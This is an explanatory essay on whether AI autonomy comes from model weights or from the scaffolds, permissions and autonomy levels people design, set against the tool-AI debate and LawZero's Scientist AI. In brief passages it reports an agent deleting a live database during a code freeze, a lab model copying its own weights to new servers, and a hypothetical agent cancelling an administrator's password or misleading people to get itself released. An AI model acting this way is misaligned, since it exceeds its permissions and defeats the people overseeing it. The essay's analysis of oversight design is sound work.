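# Whether AI autonomy is an inherent property or a design choice that can be regulated

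## Model files, the software that runs them, and what is in dispute

Autonomy, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the degree to which a system acts without human direction or approval. Companies now sell AI systems that search the web, write and run programs and make purchases, often for long stretches with nobody watching. Researchers, executives and lawmakers disagree about where this autonomy comes from. Sceptics of AI danger point out that a trained AI model is a file of numbers that does nothing until someone runs it, and that people add the software, tools and passwords that let it act. If so, autonomy is a design choice, and governments can regulate it as they regulate other tools. Their opponents reply that training puts the ability to act alone, and perhaps a tendency to do so, into the numbers, and that competition makes it hard for companies to withhold autonomy.

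### From a file to an action

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions made of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight or parameter, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, makes a file of about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Training sets a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program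 scores the attempts, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever behaviour earned reward, which is usually but not always what the developer wanted. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often score the attempts without a person.

To run the finished model, a program loads the weights into a computer's memory, converts the input text into numbers and uses the weights to calculate a score for every possible next fragment of text. The calculation produces only these scores and does not open files or send emails. The program then picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the output is complete.

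For that the model needs a scaffold, the software around it that calls it repeatedly, gives it tools and memory, and carries out its outputs. (Some sources say "harness" or "runtime".) A model together with a scaffold and tools is an AI agent. The core of a scaffold is short:

```
1   text = instructions + tool_descriptions + users_goal
2   repeat at most 100 times:
3       output = run_model(weights, text)
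4       text = text + output
5       if output contains no tool request: stop
6       request = parse(output)
7       if request needs approval and the person refuses:
8           result = "refused"
9       else: result = execute(request)
10      text = text + result
```

Suppose a shop manager asks such an agent how many customers ordered something in September. Line 1 builds one text from general instructions, a description of a tool called `query` that sends commands to the shop's database, and the manager's question. On line 3 the program runs the model on that text, and the output is, say, `query("SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM orders WHERE month = 9")`. This output is only a string of characters, and nothing has happened to the database yet. Line 6 picks the request out of the string, and line 7 checks whether the agent's builders wanted a person to confirm requests of this kind.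 Line 9 sends the command, the database returns 4,182, and line 10 adds that number to the end of the text. The loop goes back to line 3, and the model runs on the longer text. This time the output is an ordinary sentence giving the manager the figure. Because it contains no tool request, line 5 ends the loop.

A command to delete the customer records would travel by the same route. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web-publishing software Drupal, writes that a model can generate a database command, but whether it runs depends on the agent's tools and permissions and on the access that the computer, the network and the database allow. Sometimes these controls allow too much. *Much Ado About Autonomy*, a commentator's 2026 essay, describes how an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 during a code freeze,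 when nobody is supposed to change anything.

The loop holds most of the controls a cautious person would want, including the list of tools, the limit of 100 rounds, and the approval step on line 7. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls the division of control between the trained model and the engineered software "a design decision". Designers can keep the controls outside the model, where people can log and restrict each request, or they can train more of the control into the model, which the paper predicts will make agents more robust and harder to audit. But the plan is not written into the loop's ten lines. It comes from the output of line 3, which determines how to phrase a database query, what to try after an error, and which of twenty files matters.

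### Three meanings of autonomy

The question "is this system autonomous?" has at least three answers, because people use "autonomous" to mean three things. *Ability to act alone* is how long and difficult a task the system can complete without help. *Tendency to act alone* is how readily it takes steps nobody asked for or authorised when it has the chance. *Permission to act alone* is what the people who deploy it let it do without asking them.

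Official documents make a similar division in different terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for humans losing control of an AI system: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. The European Union AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), which model developers can sign to show that they comply with EU law, lists capabilities, propensities and "affordances" as separate sources of risk. It includes autonomy both as a capability ("to operate autonomously") and as an affordance, under the level of human oversight.

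A joke program shows how little a model's permission to act depends on its skill or on any tendency to take unrequested steps. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an essay on engineering for safety, imagines a system whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". The most capable model in the world, placed inside it, would keep all the skill it gained in training but have almost no permission to act. Nobody would find out whether the weights also carried such a tendency, because the program passes on one of two labels and discards everything else. If an engineer then replaced the two-label filter with the ten-line loop and an administrator's password, the weights would be unchanged, but the model would be permitted to do almost anything, and the tendency, if there is one, could affect what the system does.

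*Much Ado About Autonomy* distinguishes loose autonomy, in which people set the objective and the agent carries it out, from strict autonomy, in which the agent originates its own objectives. It concludes that strict autonomy is an illusion today, since agents inherit their goals and credentials from people. That may be right about most agents, but the worry about tendency remains, because an agent pursuing a user's goal can take steps the user never authorised, as Replit's customer found.

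### The sceptic's argument

Put together from several writers, the case for treating autonomy as a design choice runs as follows.

1. Weights do nothing until someone runs them.
2. People decide whether to run them, in what software and with which tools.
3. So people supply the autonomy.
4. What people supply, governments can regulate, as they do with other tools.

Step 1 is true. *Is an AI model software*, a programmer's post, argues that a model that outputs program code is no more software than a data file that contains snippets of code. The programmer later added a note granting that one could call the weights the program's logic, since they do what if-then branches do in ordinary software. *Back to basics* (acarno, 2025), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, makes a similar point. An email program still reads email if its icon file is replaced, whereas new weights can make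 the whole package do something else.

It follows from step 1 that somebody has to run a model file before it does anything, which is useful to know, but not that running it is harmless. A computer virus on a disk also does nothing until a machine runs it, and no security officer would call it safe for that reason. Safety depends on what happens when the file runs and how easily someone can run it.

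Step 2 is true of nearly every agent in use, with two qualifications. First, "people" covers several parties. Buytaert lists a developer who trains the model and decides on its release, a repository that may host the file, a product builder who connects the model to data and tools, and a user who sets it to work. Each controls a different chance to prevent harm, and none controls all of them. Second, people usually choose a range of actions and leave the particular ones open. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn and which must sometimes brake before anyone could be consulted. Similarly, a person who gives an agent access to a computer's command line allows thousands of possible commands that the person never considered.

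A more remote possibility is that an agent could start further copies of its model without anyone deciding that it should. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, cites a laboratory study in which a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to new servers. It adds that models at that time could not reliably complete key steps of this process outside the laboratory, such as passing the identity checks of companies that rent out computers.

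The argument goes wrong at step 3, or at least moves too fast. Steps 1 and 2 are about permission, but the conclusion is about autonomy as a whole, which also includes ability and tendency. A weak model in the ten-line loop, with the same tools and passwords, gets very little done. The difference between that agent and a good one lies largely in the weights, though how much the scaffold adds has to be tested by experiment. Tendencies can also come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

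Because people also do the training, a sceptic can fairly reply that people supply ability and tendency as well as permission. Step 3 then holds only if "supply" includes causing behaviour without choosing all of it. The people who write line 7 of the loop choose what it does, but the same report notes that developers cannot fully predict or control which behaviours training will produce. Regulators can still place duties on people who cause an effect without choosing it, but telling them to choose differently is no longer enough.

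The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a similar position that does not need the strong form of step 3. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They would look for safety in the setting, because misuse depends on it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, accepts many of their points but rejects the generalisation, arguing that some protective measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use. Judging by the loop, the reply seems right, because although an approval step belongs in the scaffold, any disposition to bypass approval steps that training produces is in the weights, and the scaffold can only limit its effects.

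Step 4 brings in government. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and argue that this doesn't require drastic policy. Buytaert uses car regulation as the model. Governments set safety standards for manufacturers, test drivers before licensing them, limit drivers' blood alcohol and license the bars that serve them, so each rule applies to whoever controls the relevant decision. Korzekwa (2023) disputes this kind of comparison in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, complaining that many proposals for regulation fail to confront the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. This disagreement reflects a difference in method. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, observe that traditional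 safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, including the road layout and the weather, while people who work on the most advanced models look at what the model could do in any context, such as evade human control.

Whether step 4 holds depends on how many people can choose to grant autonomy and on what they gain by granting it. If each of *n* holders of a model has an independent probability *p* of removing the approval step in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, five companies give a chance of about 5%, and a thousand holders give more than 99.99%. The 1% is only for illustration, and real holders are not independent. Still, the law has two separate jobs, because penalties and inspections lower *p*, but only decisions about who gets the weights affect *n*. With an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has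 published, *n* includes everyone with enough hardware. Buytaert, who favours open weights, concedes that a developer cannot withdraw every copy or make sure that the safeguards stay in place.

How much a single defector matters depends on the harm. A shop whose careless agent wipes the shop's database has mostly hurt itself, and will probably be more careful afterward. But if an agent can break into other people's computers, one holder of the model files may be enough to cause serious harm to others.

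### The opposing argument

The argument that autonomy will come whatever designers prefer has three steps. Letters keep them apart from the sceptic's.

A. Capability makes autonomy useful.

B. Usefulness creates pressure to grant it.

C. Pressure defeats restraint.

There are good arguments for Step A. Approving an agent's actions takes human time, and it takes more as the agent becomes able to do more. If an agent makes 200 tool requests in an hour and a person spends 15 seconds on each, checking takes 50 minutes, which the person could have spent doing some of the work. Chai and Railton argue, more fundamentally, that acting is itself a way of learning. They point to AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself, and whose developers found that it improved as they removed human input. If that holds in general, a developer who keeps a system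 from acting during training also makes it less intelligent. But games have fixed rules and mistakes in them do little harm, so it is less clear that an agent in a company's accounts department would benefit in the same way.

For step B, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the pressure to economic incentives, strategic rivalry, and the expectation that early adopters will keep a lasting advantage. It warns that deployers may cut back on safeguards, including limits on permissions, when these are costly or slow to develop.

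Step C is the weak step, because pressure to do something does not make it inevitable. Bars profit from every drink they sell, but states license them, and many states hold them liable when they serve a visibly drunk customer who then injures someone. These rules are imperfect, but they do restrain bars. *Much Ado About Autonomy* predicts some restraint even without laws, because businesses with customers and legal duties to their owners will not give strict autonomy to agents that could go rogue. That prediction covers agents that set their own objectives. It is less reassuring about agents that work towards a human objective for long periods without supervision, and the same essay welcomes such long runs. Assuming that step C is true also has a drawback. An essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review argues that when people treat the pace of AI as predetermined, it becomes hard even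 to ask whether anyone wants the result.

Step C and the sceptic's step 4 differ on whether rules and self-restraint can hold when the people bound by them would gain by abandoning them. This is a factual question, and we can't settle it by showing that a file is inert or that an agent is useful. Eight cases bear on this question and on the steps that lead up to it.

| Case | What it tests |
|---|---|
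| The proposal to build only tools, which leave every action to a person | Step A: whether capable systems are much less useful without autonomy |
| One agent designed at five levels of autonomy | Step 2: whether designers can set permission separately from ability |
| The same model in different scaffolds | Step 3: how much of ability and tendency people add after training |
| Users of Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, who came to approve fewer actions | Step B: whether usefulness wears down oversight in practice |
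| The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, by agents of the AI company OpenAI | Steps 2 and 3: whether agents stay within what people meant to permit |
| Models anyone can download and run as agents | Step 4: whether regulation works when the holders are very many |
| Laws on automated driving and on AI agents | Step 4: whether governments can regulate autonomy as they do other tools |
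| Companies that withheld autonomy in 2026 | Step C: whether restraint survives competition |

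## The proposal to build only tools, from 2012 to Scientist AI

If designers add autonomy, they can also choose to leave it out and build tool AI, systems that only answer, predict or recommend and leave every action to a person. Researchers have debated this proposal since at least 2012. It bears on step A of the case that autonomy will come regardless, which claims that capability makes autonomy useful. If tools could do nearly everything that agents do, companies would have little reason to build agents, and little would be lost by a rule against them.

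### Karnofsky's map software and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. One of his objections was that the institute simply assumed such a machine would be an agent. He thought it could instead be a tool, and his model was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

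Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by their instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed body of data D. A tool then displays A to the user, with its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries A out. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can choose to write "display" instead of "execute". Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software allowed this separation and expected highly intelligent software to allow it too, though he was not highly confident that intelligence always comes in separable steps.

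Karnofsky anticipated the objection that a tool might need more data, and that collecting data is an action. He answered that the program could print a suggestion about what to collect, and that people could drop particular reviews once experience showed the process was working. Others had told him that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power over rivals. He answered that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. The first answer allows autonomy to grow as people drop reviews, and the second makes tool AI depend on enforcement as well as design.

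Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He allowed that a tool might be the best thing to build, but denied that it was simple or obviously safe. Much of his reply concerns the word "display". He argued that it is harder to show people a plan none of them could have devised than to show a driver a route. The only justification that the chess computer Deep Blue could display for a move was a search tree of billions of positions, and nobody can check by eye that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer.

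Designers would therefore want the program to pick explanations that people understand, which means it would choose its words by their predicted effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the program replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which makes the forecast correct and ends the disease at no cost.

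Karnofsky responded in the comments with a design meant to avoid this. The program would print its plan by a fixed procedure that did not aim at any effect. People would question it about the plan's consequences, adjust the program until its plans looked safe, and carry them out by other means. His example of what might do the planning was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI makes its predictions from an enormous collection of programs, and that its users would have no idea what any of them represented. A fixed printout manipulates nobody, but people may not be able to understand it. If the program instead searched for wording they could understand, it would be searching for effects on people, which the design was meant to prevent.

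In a later commercial example, described by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning. In a 2019 talk, the lead researcher called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said that "we can really lead the users toward a different state". The new system still only suggested videos, but its training favoured suggestions for their later effects on viewers. Karnofsky was right that designers can withhold permission separately, but a system without permission to act can still steer the people who read its output.

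### Two arguments that agents will beat tools

Gwern argues that agents will beat tools on both economics and intelligence. The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the parts left unchanged. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a share-trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process.

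A company also gives up more output to oversight as its AI system gets faster. Suppose the system does a job in 54 minutes and a person takes another 6 to check it. Dropping the check shortens the job from 60 minutes to 54, so the company gets 11% more done. If the system becomes ten times as fast, the job takes 5.4 minutes plus the same 6 for checking, and dropping the check more than doubles the output.

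Human involvement may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Yudkowsky had already noted that most software acts without human approval. Cars adjust their fuel mixture and factory robots move their arms on their own, because human advice wouldn't help enough to justify asking for it.

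This argument is weaker where checking is a small part of the job. One of Gwern's examples of a tool is a program that picks out promising drug molecules, which doctors then test on patients. A trial takes years, so a week spent deciding whether to run it makes little difference. Gwern also grants that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some places, although he thinks "the pressure will always be there".

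The learning argument is that agents become more intelligent because they choose what to learn from. For example, a learner might have to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". With random examples, it needs roughly a thousand to locate the point to within a thousandth. It needs only about ten if it can choose them, because each test at the middle of the remaining range rules out half of that range. Gwern cites theoretical results like this one, along with the example of AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaZero, which reached professional strength by predicting moves in human games but became superhuman only after playing against itself. Choosing matters even more for a robot arm, because a large set of random movements may not include a single successful grip.

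He also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act and so be a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. It also compares only performance and leaves out the damage an agent might do while learning.

The economic argument holds without the learning argument, because even if a tool and an agent were equally intelligent, a person would still need 6 minutes to check the tool's output. Many of the "actions" Gwern counts in the learning argument take place inside a computer, such as deciding which part of a sentence to concentrate on, how long to go on calculating, or which training example to use next. AlphaGo's games against itself also took place inside a computer. A company could let a model do all of this in training and then sell it as a program that only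 answers. The learning argument therefore gives companies a reason to use reinforcement learning, but not to let the finished model do more than answer. It still weakens the case for tool AI, because any tendencies that the training produced without anyone choosing them would stay in the model's weights even if people used it only for answers.

Language models have since provided mixed evidence. They gained a great deal of general ability from pre-training on fixed collections of text, without acting in the world, which is more than Gwern's account of how poorly tools learn would suggest. But he later added that one danger of tool AI had seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. Developers have also found it worthwhile to add reinforcement learning after pre-training.

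### A tool that recommends an agent

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, gave another reason to doubt that tools would stay tools. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), he imagines someone asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, which include the tool itself. If the tool is highly intelligent, the best plan for almost any goal will involve running it as an agent. The plan need not make this explicit. It might have people copy the software into another system, or consult the tool so often that they end up following its advice on everything.

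One commenter objected that a tool stops once it has answered. A map program asked the way to Tunbridge Wells does not go on to give the route to Timbuktu, and the commenter argued that a program told to do something and stop likewise has no reason to create agents that carry on. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" does not limit what the plan contains. He is right, but the program only recommends the plan, which has no effect until somebody follows it.

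Armstrong goes further and suggests that the tool might mislead people about its plan to get itself released. This also assumes that the tool favours plans being carried out. Karnofsky's tool ranks plans by how well they would work if people followed them, and does not rank ways of presenting a plan by how likely people are to follow it.

Without that assumption, Armstrong's argument is only that a tool may accurately advise people to use an agent. A shop manager who asks a chat program how to compare 500 competitors' prices every morning may well learn that an agent would do it better than 500 separate questions. That advice is good for the reasons in the economic argument, so Armstrong's argument adds little to it. Another commenter worried that people would add autonomy in small steps, each of which looked sensible at the time. This is perhaps closer to how tools change in practice.

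### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler tried to keep the economic benefits without building one general agent. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task and limited time and computing power. One service might translate documents, another design circuits and a third test the designs. Some would develop new services, so the collection could take on any task, though no single system would need broad goals. Gwern summarises the report as predicting that narrow tools will outcompete agents economically despite the advantages of agency.

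Five years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had raised an objection in his book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Gwern quotes. Bostrom thought it infeasible to write special software for every task in a modern economy, because some tasks would change before the work was finished. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would have a great advantage. Drexler's services for making services are an answer to this objection. So far, though, Bostrom's view has held up better on breadth, because companies sell single models that translate, write programs and give advice.

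Drexler's limits can still apply to a general model. The cap of 100 rounds in a simple scaffold is one example, and a company can also restrict an agent to one database or one afternoon. These are limits on permission, and the company that sets them can lift them. Bounding each service also helps little if nobody reviews the whole. Three services that are not agents individually form one together if the first writes a plan, the second approves it and the third carries it out, with no person in between.

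### Scientist AI

The most detailed current version of the tool proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit organisation, to build what he calls Scientist AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a long-term plan to train a model of the world and a system for drawing inferences from it, both from scratch. In a later overview, LawZero defines agency in terms of affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and proposes to limit the first two while pursuing the third. These correspond closely to permission, tendency and ability. Karnofsky proposed withholding permission, and Bengio also wants to keep the tendency out of the model's weights.

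*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the central component, the Predictor. A user gives it a statement and some context, and it returns a probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideally consistent reasoner would reach by starting from fixed assumptions and updating them on all the training data.

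The Predictor can answer directly or average over explanations from another component, the Explainer. Suppose the question is whether a software patch will cause an outage, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the patch changes the login code". The Predictor gives that statement a probability of 30%, and puts the chance of an outage at 20% if the statement is true and 1% if it is false. The answer is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 6.7%. A person can inspect the explanation as well as the number.

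LawZero's effort to keep goals out of the model begins with the training data. Ordinary language models learn to continue text written by people with aims, and may learn to imitate those aims. LawZero would rewrite the data so that most statements become records of who made them. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's claim that its product is safe becomes the fact that the company said so on a certain date, and the Predictor must estimate separately whether the product is safe. Similarly, "I don't want to be switched off" would be evidence about its writer rather than a line for the model to continue. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* calls the result a "queryable" network of theories, which is not trained to act or hold a conversation.

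The training method must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers never reward or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers bring about in the world. YouTube's reinforcement learning would break this rule. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers.

From these and other assumptions Bengio and colleagues derive a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

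P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. To illustrate, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated false reassurances, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards them. These arguments are plausible, but they do not measure R or C, and the paper acknowledges that outsiders would find it hard to test for consequence invariance by observing the system's behaviour. The result also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor.

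Much of this had not been built by the second half of 2026. The July paper gives requirements for rewriting the training data but no finished algorithm. LawZero (2026) announced in the same month that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating "core components", which suggests no complete system existed. The organisation has published experiments, but on other developers' models. LawZero maintains there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is a prediction until someone builds a full Scientist AI and compares it with ordinary models, and Gwern's learning argument is a reason to doubt it. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data and cannot run an experiment to fill a gap, although people could run one and add the results to the next training set.

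One added loop would make the Predictor an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and want any agency to come from explicit code that people can audit. Such a loop might look like this:

```
1   repeat:
2       options = propose_actions(situation)
3       for each action in options:
4           success[action] = predictor("goal reached", situation, action)
5           harm[action] = predictor("harm occurs", situation, action)
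6       allowed = options with harm below the limit
7       execute(the allowed action with the highest success)
8       situation = observe()
```

Line 2 looks simple but contains most of the difficulty. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the Rubik's cube, where anyone can check a solution but researchers needed decades to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A Predictor that judges plans well can't necessarily find good ones, but an ordinary language model could propose plans for it to judge.

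The loop can also take steps that nobody wanted, even if the Predictor has no goals. Suppose the goal is to keep a website online, and one option is to cancel the password of an administrator who plans to take the site down for repairs. That would make success more likely, so line 7 selects it unless the definition of harm rules it out. The cause is a line that a programmer wrote and an inspector could find. If Scientist AI works as intended, the sceptic's claim that people supply the autonomy would be much truer of it than of today's models. But anyone with the files could delete lines 5 and 6, leaving an agent with no guardrail.

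LawZero is the best-known project to build a non-agentic AI, but it is starting with a component for agents, and its near-term plans assume that other companies will keep building them. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero would start from open-source models, and that its system would block an agent's actions when it judged them too risky. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* also describes the immediate goal as a guardrail for existing models, with a wholly new model as a possible later step. A guardrail is a sensible response to the economic argument, because a predictor that reviews actions at machine speed removes much of the reason for dropping the review.

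### What companies built

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it was close to the kind of tool Karnofsky had described. It answered questions, and people decided what to do with the answers. In March 2023 the company announced plugins that let ChatGPT search the web, run code and use other companies' services. The same month, an independent programmer published AutoGPT, a program that ran OpenAI's newest model in a loop to pursue whatever goal the user typed in. By 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic were selling agents that could operate a web browser or write and run software.

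Karnofsky was right that developers can separate calculation from execution, since companies offer the same models as tools and as agents, but he wrongly expected tools to remain the normal way to use highly capable software. Gwern's economic forecast has been more accurate, at least for long jobs with many small steps, such as programming. When someone wants a fact or a draft letter, the answer completes the job and an agent adds little, so step A is true of only some work.

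Companies preferred to build agents when a loop was easy to add, customers would pay for the result and few laws stood in the way, but none of this shows that they had to. They preferred agents because agents save labour, and new managers would face the same temptation. Still, the law can offset that saving by making companies liable for damage. At $60 an hour, the 6-minute check costs $6. Suppose one unchecked job in 10,000 does $100,000 of damage that the check would have prevented, an average of $10 per job. A company will keep the check if it must pay for the damage and drop it otherwise. If customers also pay extra for speed, the liability has to be higher to have the same effect.

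## One agent designed at five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose how often an agent stops for a person independently of what the agent is able to do. They describe five designs for one agent, keeping the model, tools, computer and request the same and changing only the user's role. If all five designs are possible, step 2 of the sceptic's argument holds at least for permission, because people decide how much the agent does alone. The designs are sketches rather than working systems, but some products already resemble them. Feng and colleagues place Microsoft's Copilot at the first level and OpenAI's Operator agent at the second.

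### The same request, five times

The agent in the example runs on a model that can operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. Its tools let it click and type, browse the web, write documents, and write and run programs. It shares an ordinary computer with its user, who asks for help researching how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, and ways to finish a line of code when the user opens a code editor to chart some data. It may offer help unprompted, but it acts only after the user asks or accepts.

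At level 2, the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they divide the tasks. In the example, the user gives the agent the reading and summarising but keeps the data analysis. The agent may then work through its share alone. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent reports the problem and the user decides to skip it. The user can take over the agent's work at any moment, for instance if the agent starts citing papers that don't exist.

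At level 3 the agent plans and does the work, and the user is a *consultant*. The user can no longer edit the agent's output and may have no way to take over, but can pause the agent and send it comments. If the user wants to see the research questions before any statistics, the agent removes the statistical step from its plan. It also asks the user which topics it should read about in more depth and whether its sources are reliable.

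At level 4, the user is an *approver* and hears from the agent much less. Before work starts, the user can list actions that need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent displays its plan without asking for comments, chooses its own datasets and ignores articles it cannot open. It asks only for a password, an access key or a sign-off. Before writing the report, it proposes a bulleted document for the user to accept or reject, whereas a level 3 agent might ask what kind of report the user wants.

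At level 5 the user is an *observer*. The agent does everything from the plan to the finished report, and when something blocks it, it tries other methods until one works. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot comment or redirect it.

Feng and colleagues recommend different levels for different uses and don't treat higher levels as better. They recommend level 1 for expert work where mistakes have serious consequences and for people learning a skill, and level 4 for jobs with many small, low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, with possible exceptions for agents in sealed environments and for material so complex that a user's corrections would make the result worse.

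### Autonomy as permission and as capacity

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from *agency*, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent's agency depends largely on its tools, and its autonomy on how far its designers let it run without the user. An agent that processes figures all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Both are forms of permission, so a designer can restrict one while expanding the other. For example, a developer who wants to drop the approval step could remove the email and payment tools at the same time.

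Other researchers use "autonomy" to mean something closer to ability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and grade it from 0 to 5 on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. They give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools a 3, and a Waymo driverless car a 4. They score an agent's effect on the world separately, so AlphaGo also gets a 3 even though it can affect only a game of Go. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers define and test agents, also treat autonomy as a capacity.

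The disagreement is partly verbal, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also write that better reasoning may significantly increase an agent's autonomy, because the agent can get past some obstacles without human guidance. This is a problem for the five levels because a level 4 agent asks for help mainly when it is stuck. Suppose a job has 200 steps and the agent gets stuck on 5% of them, so it asks for help 10 times. If the developer installs a better model that gets stuck on only 0.5%, the agent asks once. It is still a level 4 agent, but it now works alone for much longer. To keep an agent's permissions fixed as its ability grows, designers have to specify which actions need a person's involvement, rather than letting that depend on when the agent gets stuck.

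In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil rate an agent's capability (C1 to C5) separately from the autonomy it is allowed (A1 to A5). They object that the five user roles come with no method for assessing what an agent can do or how much harm it might cause. In their method, reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets the highest autonomy level they may allow. Reviewers then decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable, and move down a level each time it isn't. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, where a person starts every task, the developers must redesign the system.

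The company applied this to two of its own systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4, meaning it can carry out an open-ended job from a goal, but the company runs it at A3, where a person supervises and approves consequential actions, because a badly chosen repair can corrupt other data. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision (C3), but the company only lets it give advice (A2), because nobody can undo installing the wrong equipment at the bottom of a well. These are the company's own descriptions, and they include no figures for errors prevented or time lost. They still show that a large firm gives working systems less freedom than their capabilities would allow.

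### Who would check the level

A customer or regulator may not accept a developer's word that an agent runs at level 3. Feng and colleagues therefore propose *autonomy certificates*, which would be issued by a third party. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, which tests what AI systems can do, or a private company. The certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and surroundings. Other developers could read it before connecting their own agents to the certified one, which would help them avoid, for example, a team of only level 1 agents, all waiting for instructions.

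To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The third party would run private tests and either issue the certificate or send the application back. If the developer later added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment, the certificate would lapse until the third party reviewed the change.

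The hard part is testing an agent to determine its level. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI system stands by to help. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, the examiners assign it to level 5. If not, the helper approves or rejects its actions, then gives advice, and so on, becoming more involved until the agent passes. The least involvement the agent needs to pass determines its level.

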